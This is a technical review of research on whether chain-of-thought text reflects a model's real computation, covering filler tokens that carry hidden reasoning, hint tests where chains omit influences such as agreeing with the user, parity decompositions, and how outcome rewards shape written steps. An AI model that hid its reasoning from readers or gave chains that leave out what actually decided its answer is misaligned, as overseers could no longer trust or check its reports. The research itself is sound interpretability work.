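One of their tasks, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a short row of digits. The digits in each position are added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. For the items 05, 75, 22 and 13, the six pairs have the sums 70, 27, 18, 97, 88 and 35. Adding 13 to 97, the sum of 75 and 22, gives 00, so the answer is yes.

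In the algorithm that Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot handles one pair independently of the others. One layer computes all the pair sums at once. For each sum, the next layer searches for an item that brings it to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found such an item.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained small transformers with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 three-digit items, models that wrote filler dots before answering were right every time. Models that answered at once reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes over the training data. Both kinds solved lists of six. A second task was to count the pairs that add up to zero in a list whose digits had all been shifted to disguise them. The best models scored 95.1% with a written chain, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

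To test whether the model used the dots, the researchers froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The dots therefore held information that the model needed, but a reader could not have seen it in the text.

But learning to use the dots required special training data. Half of the examples had dots, and the other half had chains that wrote out the pair sums, so the training text included the parallel method. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than models without them. In another kind of chain, the choice of each step depended on earlier results, as it usually does when people reason in writing. Models trained on these chains gained nothing from dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models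 of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had shown no benefit in earlier tests.

### Filler tokens in larger models

That conclusion no longer holds. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which newer commercial models answered more accurately with filler, without special training. On questions that combine three facts, counting up to 300 before answering raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%.

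Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in large models with public weights. In one task, the model has to recall a number and add a given one to it, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. In another, it has to solve a short system of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. This takes the model from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
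|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | one fact plus a number | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | sum of two facts | 27% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | equations | 31% | 46% |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on the one-fact task. Filler before the question had no effect. The benefit isn't universal. A Qwen model of similar size gained slightly on a spelling task and not at all on addition. Kimi K2.5, which was trained for reasoning, could also write the filler itself when instructed to.

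The researchers then looked for the missing steps inside the models by translating the internal values at each dot into the tokens those values most favoured. When the task was to add two facts, the first fact usually appeared at early dots, the second at later ones and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were still there but the sum was missing. When another language model interpreted the lists of favoured tokens, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases.

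To check that the answer depended on these values, Brauer and colleagues ran pairs of questions with the same given number but different facts. They copied the stored internal values at the dots from one question into the other. The answer to the question the values came from typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

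Defenders of written steps can reply that filler adds parallel work but no serial depth. Filler dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens is still a shallow circuit, which is also why filler can't raise accuracy above a task's ceiling. Internal readings from DeepSeek V3 on the equation task fit this account. With filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread across the dots. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

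The reply holds for long serial problems, such as tracking a hundred rearrangements of five objects. It doesn't rule out hidden reasoning short enough to fit into a model's layers, and the equation task shows that such reasoning can include several dependent operations. Pfau and colleagues warn that a fluent chain could serve as filler, just as dots can, while describing reasoning unrelated to the hidden computation. The swapped maze traces may be an example.

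### Reasons that a chain leaves out

A chain can also be unfaithful even when the model uses everything written in it, if something the chain leaves out determined the answer. Hint tests check for this by seeing whether a chain mentions a hint that changed the model's answer.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on reasoning models. According to Brauer and colleagues, the share of chains that revealed a hint the model had used was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time on multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this comparison covered only hints that invite a model to agree with someone's opinion.

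How often a model acknowledges a hint seems to depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The low figure is hard to interpret because a model that solves a puzzle by itself doesn't need a correct hint. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from January 2025, so its rates can't be taken as representative of current models.

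The main objection to hint tests is that a hint is very easy to use. A model can take "the answer is B" from the prompt in a single pass without writing anything down, so a chain that omits the hint is weak evidence about problems that need written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them. In one, METR gave models clues that took some working out, and nearly every chain showed the steps.

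In parity problems, written steps can make a hint's influence harder to hide. Suppose someone adds a note that the answer is 0 to the running example, where the correct chain ends in 1. To follow the note, a model has to write a wrong XOR somewhere or give an answer that contradicts its last step, and a reader who knows the relevant positions can spot either. On a multiple-choice history question, a model can often write a plausible argument for whichever option is hinted.

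This objection works well against the claim that chains are generally worthless as evidence. It doesn't address influences that need no steps, such as a tendency to agree with the user or to prefer one kind of answer, and a reader may care about these more than about the arithmetic. These influences also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard benchmarks and counted it as a sign of unfaithfulness when a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Each chain may look reasonable by itself, and only comparing them shows that the stated reasons can't have settled both answers. Reasoning models did better than others but were still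 not entirely faithful.

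## One function has many decompositions

Suppose a model relies on every token of its chain and each token means what a reader takes it to mean, so the sceptics' worries don't apply. The chain then shows how the model reached this answer, but it doesn't settle how the function itself divides into parts, because a function like parity can be split into correct steps in many ways.

### Three chains for the same eight bits

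The relevant positions in the running example hold 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, so the answer is 1. Three chains that reach it are:

| Chain | Tokens | Rule for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Running XOR | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | XOR of the previous token and the next relevant bit (the first token joins two bits) |
| Tree of pairs | 1, 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0, then 1 | XOR of two relevant bits or of two earlier tokens |
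| Binary count | 0, 1, 0, 1 | test whether the ones not yet accounted for number at least 8, 4, 2 or 1 |

All three rules give the right answer on every one of the 65,536 inputs, but they pass through different intermediate values. The sixth token of the running XOR is the parity of seven bits, which appears nowhere in the tree. In the count, only the last token is a parity. The first three are the eights, fours and twos digits of the number 5 in binary.

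A single chain may not be enough to identify the rule behind it. If the relevant positions held 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the running XOR and the tree would both produce 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The two chains coincide on one input in 32, so a reader would have to compare several inputs to tell the rules apart.

There are far more than three options, since eight bits can be joined by two-bit XORs in 13 × 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 135,135 different ways. Of these, 20,160 are running XORs in different orders, 315 are balanced trees like the one above, and the rest have shapes in between. A chain can also XOR in the irrelevant bit at position 3 and XOR it out again later, which makes it two tokens longer but still correct on every input. Because this can be repeated any number of times, there are infinitely many correct chains.

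Parity can also be decomposed into steps other than XORs. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) trains a model that can delete tokens as well as write them. To find the parity of a string, the model repeatedly removes pairs of identical bits until either nothing or a single 1 remains. The remaining string is the partial result, and no token stands for the parity so far. The paper compares this model with an autoregressive one that writes the running XOR.

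### Telling the chains apart by flipping a token

An experimenter can distinguish the three chains by flipping one token and letting the model recompute the tokens after it. The results below follow from each chain's arithmetic, assuming the model carries out every later step correctly.

| Chain | Token flipped | Chain afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running XOR | third, from 1 to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
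| Tree of pairs | third, from 1 to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Binary count | first, from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Binary count | second, from 1 to 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Binary count | third, from 0 to 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

In both the running XOR and the tree, flipping any token changes the answer for every input, because an XOR changes whenever exactly one of its inputs does and each token has only one path to the answer. The chains differ in which later tokens change. Flipping a token in the running XOR changes every token after it, whereas flipping the third token in the tree changes only the sixth and seventh, because the fourth and fifth don't depend on it.

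Changing a digit of the count has a different effect. If the second digit changes from 1 to 0, the model still has all five ones to account for, so it writes 1 for the twos, which leaves three, and 1 for the last digit. The answer stays 1. In general, changing a 0 to a 1 in this chain makes every later digit 0, and changing a 1 to a 0 makes every later digit 1, whatever the true parity. Whether the answer changes therefore depends on the input. With four ones among the relevant bits instead of five, the same flip of the second digit would change the answer from 0 to 1.

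A common test of faithfulness is to change a written step and check whether the answer changes too. This test can miss a step that the model used. The model used the second digit of the count, as the change in the third digit shows, but the answer happened to come out the same. An experimenter who looks only at the final answer therefore needs to try several inputs or know in advance which decomposition the model uses.

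Changing the input also helps show how the decompositions differ. Swapping the bits at positions 1 and 16 doesn't change the count, since the number of ones is the same, but it changes the first six tokens of the running XOR and four of the seven tokens in the tree.

### Fewer tokens mean larger steps

The count is shorter than the other two chains because each of its tokens takes more computation to produce. Malach studies this tradeoff using length complexity, the smallest number of tokens a class of predictors needs to compute every function in a given class.

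For linear predictors computing parities of up to d bits, the length complexity is O(log d), meaning it grows no faster than the logarithm of d. The binary count achieves this. A linear predictor can't follow the table's rules for the running XOR or the tree, because it can't compute an XOR in one token. Whether a step counts as small therefore depends on the model as well as the function.

Malach also considers predictors that can write the parity of up to r earlier values as one token. The length complexity is then Θ(d/r), which means it is proportional to d/r up to constant factors. (Malach writes n for d and k for r.) A tree in which each token combines r values achieves this length. No chain can be much shorter, because each relevant bit must be an input to some token and each token has at most r inputs.

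Larger steps are harder to learn. For a large family of methods that includes variants of gradient descent, the time needed to learn a parity of up to r bits out of d grows roughly as (d/r)ʳ. The table shows the trade-off for 64 input bits, 32 of them relevant.

| Values each token may join | Tokens needed | Possible sets of inputs for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 |
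| 8 | 5 | 4.4 billion |
| 16 | 3 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 32 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is the original problem of learning from answers alone.

The count seems to be an exception to this trade-off. For 32 relevant bits it needs only six tokens, each of which may depend on all 32 bits, yet linear predictors of these tokens are easy to learn because a threshold on a count gives separate evidence about each bit, which a parity doesn't. In the running example, the second digit of the count is 1 for 77% of inputs where the bit at position 1 is 1, and for 50% of inputs where it is 0. The XOR of positions 1 and 4 is 1 half the time in either case. So the difficulty of a step depends on the kind of operation as well as the number of values it combines.

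Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, calculate the effect of leaving steps out of a chain of two-bit XORs. They call a value an order-r interaction if it depends on r inputs jointly but is independent of any smaller subset of them. The fifth token of the tree is an order-2 interaction of the first two tokens. If those tokens are missing, it becomes an order-4 interaction of the bits at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8.

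In their one-layer transformer, the part of the gradient that points to the right inputs shrinks as m⁻ʳ, where m is the number of positions the model can attend to. For this signal to stand out from the noise, the number of examples has to grow at least as fast as m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, ignoring a logarithmic factor. That is m² for r = 2, close to the requirement in Kim and Suzuki's proof, and m⁶ for r = 4. If there are 16 positions and we ignore constants, omitting one level of the tree raises the required number of examples from 256 to about 17 million.

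Some steps can be omitted without this problem. Li and colleagues give the example of going from the Louvre to Europe without mentioning the places in between. A model can learn that link directly as an association, so it has no hidden calculation to perform. In arithmetic, though, the model usually has to calculate the omitted values without writing them down.

A chain of thought can be shorter because it uses a decomposition with fewer steps, or because the model carries out some steps where a reader can't see them. Li and colleagues replaced written steps with latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words, and trained them to match the intermediate states of the reasoning. On logic problems phrased in ordinary language, they report accuracy comparable to a written chain's at 54.4 times the speed.

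### The same steps in different orders

The chains in a training set may all be running XORs but take the relevant bits in different orders. Joshi and colleagues also wrote out the first bit, so there are k! possible chains for k relevant positions, or 40,320 for eight. They trained four-layer transformers on 100-bit inputs, either with one fixed order or with a new random order for every example.

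With 50 relevant positions, models trained on random orders still reached 100% accuracy, but they needed more training. The number of examples needed to pass 95% accuracy grew about in proportion to the number of relevant positions with random orders, but stayed almost the same with one fixed order.

With a fixed order, each step gives information about one position. The change from the third value to the fourth, for instance, always equals the same input bit. Random orders remove that link. Joshi and colleagues prove that, once the input is known, a randomly ordered chain carries no information about the relevant positions except how many of them hold a one. For the running example, a chain that includes the first bit is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Starting from 0, its value changes five times, which shows only that five of the relevant positions hold a one. The binary count 0, 1, 0, 1 contains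 the same information.

A model trained on random orders can't predict which bit the next step of a training chain will use. Its best estimate of the probability that this bit is 1 is the share of ones among the relevant bits not yet used. In the running example, the first token is 1 with probability 5/8, because five of the eight relevant bits are ones. An ideal predictor would therefore count the remaining ones, although its chain would look like a running XOR. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of examples, which don't show whether their transformers worked this way.

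For other functions, mixing decompositions can make learning infeasible, not just slower. Joshi and colleagues consider a set of correct chains from several sources, each with its own decomposition. Every source covers the whole range of inputs, and the chains aren't labeled by source. For some functions, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from such a mixture to predict appreciably better than guessing, even though a small subset of the chains from any one source would be enough to learn the function. The proof requires a number of sources that grows slowly with the size of the problem, but Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough.

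### What a faithful chain records

A faithful chain of thought is evidence of how a particular model reached a particular answer. If flips and swaps confirm that a model computes the running XOR, then it did take the XOR of positions 1 and 4 and continue from there. This doesn't show that parity is a sequence of XORs, or that another model with the same accuracy works the same way.

Some facts about the function hold for every decomposition, such as which eight positions matter and that their order doesn't. But an experimenter can discover these without a chain, by changing input bits and watching the answer. A chain mostly adds the intermediate values, which vary from one decomposition to another.

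This limits the view that written steps spell out the function's own decomposition. Danhofer and colleagues' definition of compositional sparsity and their result on learning both need only one sparse graph, and any sparse graph will do. The binary count doesn't fit the definition, because each digit can depend on all the relevant bits, however many there are. It would fit if small additions replaced each threshold test, but the chain doesn't contain those additions. A chain can therefore be faithful, easy to learn and short without showing a sparse decomposition.

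The more finely a chain divides the work, the more precisely a reader can locate an error. Each token of the running XOR leaves one two-bit operation and the choice of position unwritten, so the reader can trace a wrong token to that operation. Each digit of the count leaves a whole addition unwritten. If the second digit is wrong, the reader can see that the model miscounted, but not which bits it missed or counted by mistake. The final sum in Malach's multiplication chains leaves out its intermediate steps in the same way.

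A model can lengthen a chain with steps that cancel out, so a longer chain doesn't always reveal more. But for steps of a given kind, length complexity sets a minimum chain length. If a chain for the parity of 32 relevant bits has only five tokens, at least one token must combine eight or more values, and the text won't show how they were combined.

### Why a network settles on one decomposition

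Danhofer and colleagues list this as an open question. They suggest that the network's architecture, the course of training or properties of the data might favour some decompositions over others, and ask whether anyone could predict or control that preference. They consider the answer important for interpretability.

In the simple cases, architecture clearly affects the choice of decomposition. A linear predictor can't compute a two-bit XOR in a single step. Kim and Suzuki's network has two-bit parity built in, so pairs of bits are the natural unit for each step. Their level-by-level version also suits a balanced tree, which takes log₂ k rounds, while a running XOR would take k − 1. These design choices, together with the labels, fix the decomposition before training starts.

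Less is known about what happens when a network could learn any of several decompositions. Beneventano and colleagues (2024) found that stochastic gradient descent can identify the relevant inputs in a network's first layer. Danhofer and colleagues, who cite this result, leave open whether stochastic gradient descent can also find the smaller functions that combine those inputs without further constraints.

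*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) provides some direct evidence that models can learn different decompositions of the same function. The study mostly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, further trained to predict the combined result of a series of permutations after each one. Some of the trained models showed signs of an algorithm that combines neighbouring permutations group by group, while others showed signs of a related algorithm that also uses parity (whether the combined permutation is odd or even). Both patterns appeared across different architectures, model sizes and starting weights.

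The task was the same in both cases, so the function alone doesn't determine which decomposition a network learns. A model that uses one of the algorithms must show the signs the study tests for, but a model could also show them for other reasons. The tests could therefore rule out some algorithms, but the exact mechanism in any one model is probably more complicated than either of the two algorithms.

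## Whether the model finds the steps or is given them

In the basic theorems about parity, someone who already knows the function writes the training chains, so a trained model's readable chain shows that person's decomposition, such as a running XOR or a tree of pairs. But developers also train language models by rewarding correct answers without specifying any steps. If orderly steps appear under this training, a teacher may not have chosen them. Several studies have tested this on small problems, and the outcome depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand.

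### Scratchpads with and without guidance

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied scratchpads, the text a model writes before its answer. They asked which functions a transformer can learn from random starting weights. They measured difficulty by the globality degree, which is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry non-negligible information about the answer.

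Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the connections of a graph that forms either two separate rings of n points or one ring of 2n points, and the model must decide whether two given points are in the same ring. With n = 4, any three connections look the same in both cases, so a learner must consider at least four at once. In general, the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 updates.

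An agnostic scratchpad lets the model write many tokens before it answers, but training compares only the last token with the correct answer. Abbe and colleagues prove that, on a variant of the cycle task, full gradient descent with this scratchpad still fails to beat guessing by any useful margin. They conjecture that the same holds for every task whose globality degree grows with the input. Kim and Suzuki's direct model, which wrote a chain but was trained with labels only for the answer, failed on parity in the same way.

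An educated scratchpad contains steps designed by someone who knows the task. It can overcome the barrier if each written token depends on only a few earlier ones, as in the running XOR. But some educated scratchpads work only on inputs like those in training. In an inductive scratchpad, which is one kind of educated scratchpad, the model learns a rule for turning one state into the next and applies it repeatedly. Models trained this way on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits. On addition, they generalized from 10 digits to 18 with one format and from 4 to 26 with another.

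A person still designs the steps in both the educated and the inductive scratchpads. But the negative results for agnostic scratchpads concern models that start from random weights. Developers usually train language models with rewards only after pretraining them to predict the next token in large amounts of text.

### Why a reward for the answer is a weak guide

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step.

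For parity, outcome rewards have the same problem as labels for answers alone. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, show that the bound by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies to the gradient of the average reward, whatever the model writes before its answer. When there are many candidate parities, the reward therefore gives almost no information about which one is right.

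*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* analyses the problem one step at a time. It assumes that the model already has a set of operations and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For each operation, the paper defines the task-advantage ratio as

P(correct answer given that the model chooses the operation) / P(correct answer given that it does not).

On average, an outcome reward makes an operation more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

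In the parity version, the model reads the input from left to right and, at each position, either XORs the bit into the running value or copies the value unchanged. Suppose there are 16 bits and the model starts by choosing at random. The correct choice at position 1 helps only if the other 15 choices are also correct, which happens once in 32,768 attempts. Otherwise, the answer is right half the time. The correct choice therefore raises the success rate from 50% to about 50.0015%, and each additional bit halves this advantage.

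Other problems are much easier. For example, if every wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer, each correct choice has a ratio of at least 2, however long the chain is. The paper proves that the number of updates needed then grows only with the square of the chain's length. It argues that ordinary reasoning problems are closer to this case than to parity, because a language model can often recover from a mistake. This assumption is plausible, but the theorem doesn't test it.

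Outcome rewards can also favour the wrong steps. In another example from the paper, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two tokens. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt but "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. Writing 1 then succeeds with probability p, because the other token must also be 1, and writing 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts below 1/3 learns to write "2, 2", and its accuracy levels off at 50%, although always writing "1, 1" would give 100%.

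### Rare worked examples followed by rewards

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied models that saw the right steps only rarely during pretraining. The task was to compute the parity of all the input bits. A fraction p of the pretraining sequences were long, with the running parity written out after every bit, and the rest were short, with only the answer. Each sequence finished with an end marker, so the model also learned when to stop.

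With 50 bits and p = 0.25, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it sampled each token according to its probabilities, but only half the time when it always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding). Training on more than 12 million sequences did not change this. The model had learned the long chains, whose steps involve only two bits, but not how to answer directly. When sampling, it therefore wrote a correct long chain a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed the answer in one token.

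Greedy decoding never produced the long chain because it stopped after one token. A long chain always begins with a copy of the first input bit. A short sequence begins with the parity, and a model that can't compute the parity gives 0 and 1 equal probability there. The first input bit is therefore the most likely first token. But only 40% of the training sequences that begin with this bit are long, so the most likely next token is the end marker. Given the 16-bit string from the running example, such a model would write 1 and stop, although the correct answer is 0 because the string has eight ones.

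If p is above 1/3, the long sequences become the majority at this point. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this threshold for a series of linear predictors and found the same threshold in the transformers they trained. Above it, greedy decoding succeeded after pretraining alone.

Below the threshold, they switched to reinforcement learning and compared three algorithms.

| Algorithm | How it uses the rewards |
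|---|---|
| STaR | keeps only the rewarded responses, trains the model to predict them, and repeats with the updated model |
| REINFORCE | weights each response by its reward minus the average reward |
| GRPO | samples several responses to the same input, weights each by how its reward compares with the group's average, and limits the size of each change |

They also compared two rewards. One checked only the last token before the end marker. The other accepted a response only if it was either the complete correct chain or the correct one-token answer.

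At p = 0.25, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100% after a small number of rewarded sequences, and responses grew from one token to 50. This happened with all three algorithms and both rewards, except that STaR became unstable with the answer-only reward and very random sampling. At p = 0.05, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining updates but succeeded more often after 50,000.

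The chains grow because long responses are right more often. Under STaR, nearly all the long responses earn the reward, but only half of the short ones do. The next round of training therefore contains a larger share of long responses. If this share is p in one round, it becomes 2p/(1 + p) in the next, which doubles the ratio of long to short responses. The formula gives the following shares:

| Share of long sequences in pretraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
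|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% |

Greedy decoding switches to the long chain once the share passes one third, after one, four and six rounds respectively. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure takes polynomially many updates unless long sequences are exponentially rare. The theorem covers STaR with the reward that checks the whole chain, so the evidence for the answer-only reward comes from the experiments alone.

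The chain grew under reinforcement learning because the model had learned to compute parity with written steps and not in a single token. The common explanation for longer chains, that hard problems need more successive operations, can't apply here because a shallow transformer can represent the parity of all its input bits. With 11 or 12 bits, some models eventually learned to answer correctly in one token if pretraining went on long enough.

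### Where the steps in these experiments came from

The reward increased the use of a decomposition that the researchers had put into the pretraining data. Other training choices also affect which decomposition the model continues to use. In a further experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues added medium-length chains that skip every second running parity. With 15 bits, they made 10% of the sequences long and 10% medium.

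When reinforcement learning began after 5,000 pretraining updates, the final model wrote almost only long chains. By 50,000 updates, the model had also learned medium chains, whose steps are harder because each one adds two new bits. When reinforcement learning began at that point, the final model wrote both kinds. Adding a length penalty made this later model accurate and brief, but it caused training to fail when reinforcement learning began after 5,000 updates. The function and the reward for correct answers were the same throughout, so the kind of chain a model ended up writing depended on when reinforcement learning began and whether length was penalized.

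Training with rewards can also improve on imperfect examples. In one test, every step of the long chains had a 10% chance of being wrong, and errors carried over to later steps. After pretraining, the model's answers seemed no better than guesses, but with some combinations of algorithm and sampling, training with rewards produced a model that solved the task. The pretraining text still contained the right procedure, since the correct value remained the most likely one at each step.

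When a model failed to learn the steps in pretraining, reinforcement learning did not make up for it. In multiplying two five-digit numbers, a model that had seen worked solutions in 25% of its data went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect accuracy after reinforcement learning. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in 10% of the data, none of three models learned to write out the steps, and reinforcement learning also failed.

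Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment on grade-school word problems with Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model from Meta. They first trained it on solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Training with rewards then quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model trained on full solutions. After that, it kept improving and wrote solutions unlike those in the training set. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining. Someone who knew only the small training set might think the model had discovered these solutions.

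One response from the start of this experiment shows how little the reward constrained the reasoning. The problem asked for a girl's age, and the correct answer was 13. The model wrote only "could not solve the problem" as its reasoning, then answered 13 and received a high reward. Such lucky guesses matter less if written reasoning leads to correct answers more often, but the reward favours reasoning only through its effect on the answer.

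### Learning the steps together or one by one

Process rewards give the model more information, but someone has to know what each step should be. Lyu and colleagues compare process rewards with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct responses. They use Kim and Suzuki's tree of pairs and a similar one-layer transformer.

The process reward and supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing differ mainly in what counts as correct after a mistake. In the running example, token 17 should be 1 and token 18 should be 0, so token 21, their XOR, should be 1. Suppose the model writes 0 for token 17. The process reward judges token 21 by the values the model actually wrote, so it rewards 0. In supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing, the label for token 21 is still 1, so a model that combines tokens 17 and 18 correctly is penalised for the earlier error.

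| Training | How training judges a step | Order in which the model learns the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with process rewards | against the right result for the model's own earlier steps | all in one update |
| Supervised fine-tuning with teacher forcing | against the correct chain, with the correct earlier steps supplied | all in one update |
| Supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing | against the correct chain, even after earlier mistakes | one level of the tree per update |
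| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | only by the final answer | no efficient learning of parity |

The eight-bit example has three levels, so supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing takes three updates. Lyu and colleagues point out that the order doesn't depend on whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. If a process reward instead compares each step with the fixed correct chain, reinforcement learning can also proceed level by level.

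These results require strong assumptions. The network has the two-bit function built in, and a mask lets each level read only the level just below it. Lyu and colleagues call this network "pretrained", but they imposed the mask by hand. The gradients are averages over all possible inputs, and each update uses only their signs. The proof also simplifies the policy gradient by crediting each step only with its own reward, not the rewards for later steps. An appendix extends the argument to the running XOR with a different mask.

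The theorem therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a whole chain at once, but not that it can find one. The mask and the process rewards contain the tree before training starts, so the model only has to learn which two values at each level belong together.

### Walking a graph one vertex at a time

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides the best theoretical evidence that outcome rewards can produce orderly steps. The input is an unordered list of the one-way links in two separate chains of n points, called vertices, followed by a starting vertex. The task is to name the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting vertex. For example, if the chains are A → B → C → D and E → F → G → H and the starting vertex is B, the answer is D. The model writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of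 either chain, and it earns a reward if this is the right end.

Under the standard assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task for every chain length in one pass. The model therefore needs written steps, but the reward doesn't determine which ones. A model could follow the links and write C, D, or it could move back and forth within the right chain, mostly backward, and still reach D. The reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, so both methods can score almost perfectly.

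Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer linear transformer learns to follow the links forward. In this simplified network, attention uses plain products instead of weights that add up to one. Training brings the probability of the correct next vertex at each step as close to 1 as desired, in time that grows with the square of the chain's length. The result also holds for starting points that never occurred in training.

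The proof uses the symmetry of the problem. The starting weights treat all vertices alike, so the model's behaviour depends on only three probabilities: going one step forward, going one step backward and switching to the other chain. The researchers define a long jump as a move that changes the distance to the end of the chain by at least two. After a long jump, symmetry makes the two ends equally likely. If h is the probability that a walk includes such a jump and S is the success rate of walks without one, the overall success rate is

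(1 − h) × S + h/2.

If the starting vertex is next to the end, a single forward step earns the reward, while a long jump leaves the result to chance, so the gradient clearly favours forward steps. Because the same three probabilities apply everywhere, a model that learns to step forward from these short examples also does so at every step of a long one.

Without short examples, the signal almost disappears. Suppose the untrained model makes a long jump at 20% of its steps and every starting vertex is at least 50 steps from the end. Fewer than 15 walks in a million avoid a long jump, so the success rate is within 0.001 percentage points of one half, and a small change in the three probabilities has almost no effect on the reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every starting point is farther from the end than a fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behaviour barely changes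 for a time that grows exponentially with n. This is much like the parity problem, where a correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too.

The positive result requires that a fixed share of the training examples start within a constant number of steps of the end. The theorem also excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, but learning still succeeded in experiments that included them, so this condition is probably an artifact of the proof.

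A more important assumption for the question of discovery is that the model is already biased toward forward steps over backward ones, by a fixed margin, before training with rewards begins. The proof therefore shows that training strengthens an existing tendency. Experiments indicate that some other assumptions, such as the symmetric starting weights and the fixed value weights, are not essential, but the researchers do not say this of the forward bias.

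The steps are also readable partly because of the set-up. The model can write only the names of vertices, and its single layer can do little computation that isn't written out, so it had no opportunity to invent a code that people can't read. It could still have learned to write vertices without following the links, so training did teach it to follow them.

### Short examples in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested their prediction on systems of equations in which each variable can depend on several others. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. A second model's pretraining had included worked solutions to easier versions of the same task.

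| Starting model | Training problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | only difficulty 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | difficulties 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | difficulties 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Model with task-specific pretraining | only difficulty 20 | 43.2% |
| Model with task-specific pretraining | difficulties 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| Model with task-specific pretraining | difficulties 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

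The hard problems have difficulty 15 for the Qwen model and 20 for the other. Both models did better on the hardest problems after training on a range of difficulties, even when that range left out the hardest ones. Further tests suggest that the easy problems caused this improvement, not just the greater variety. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

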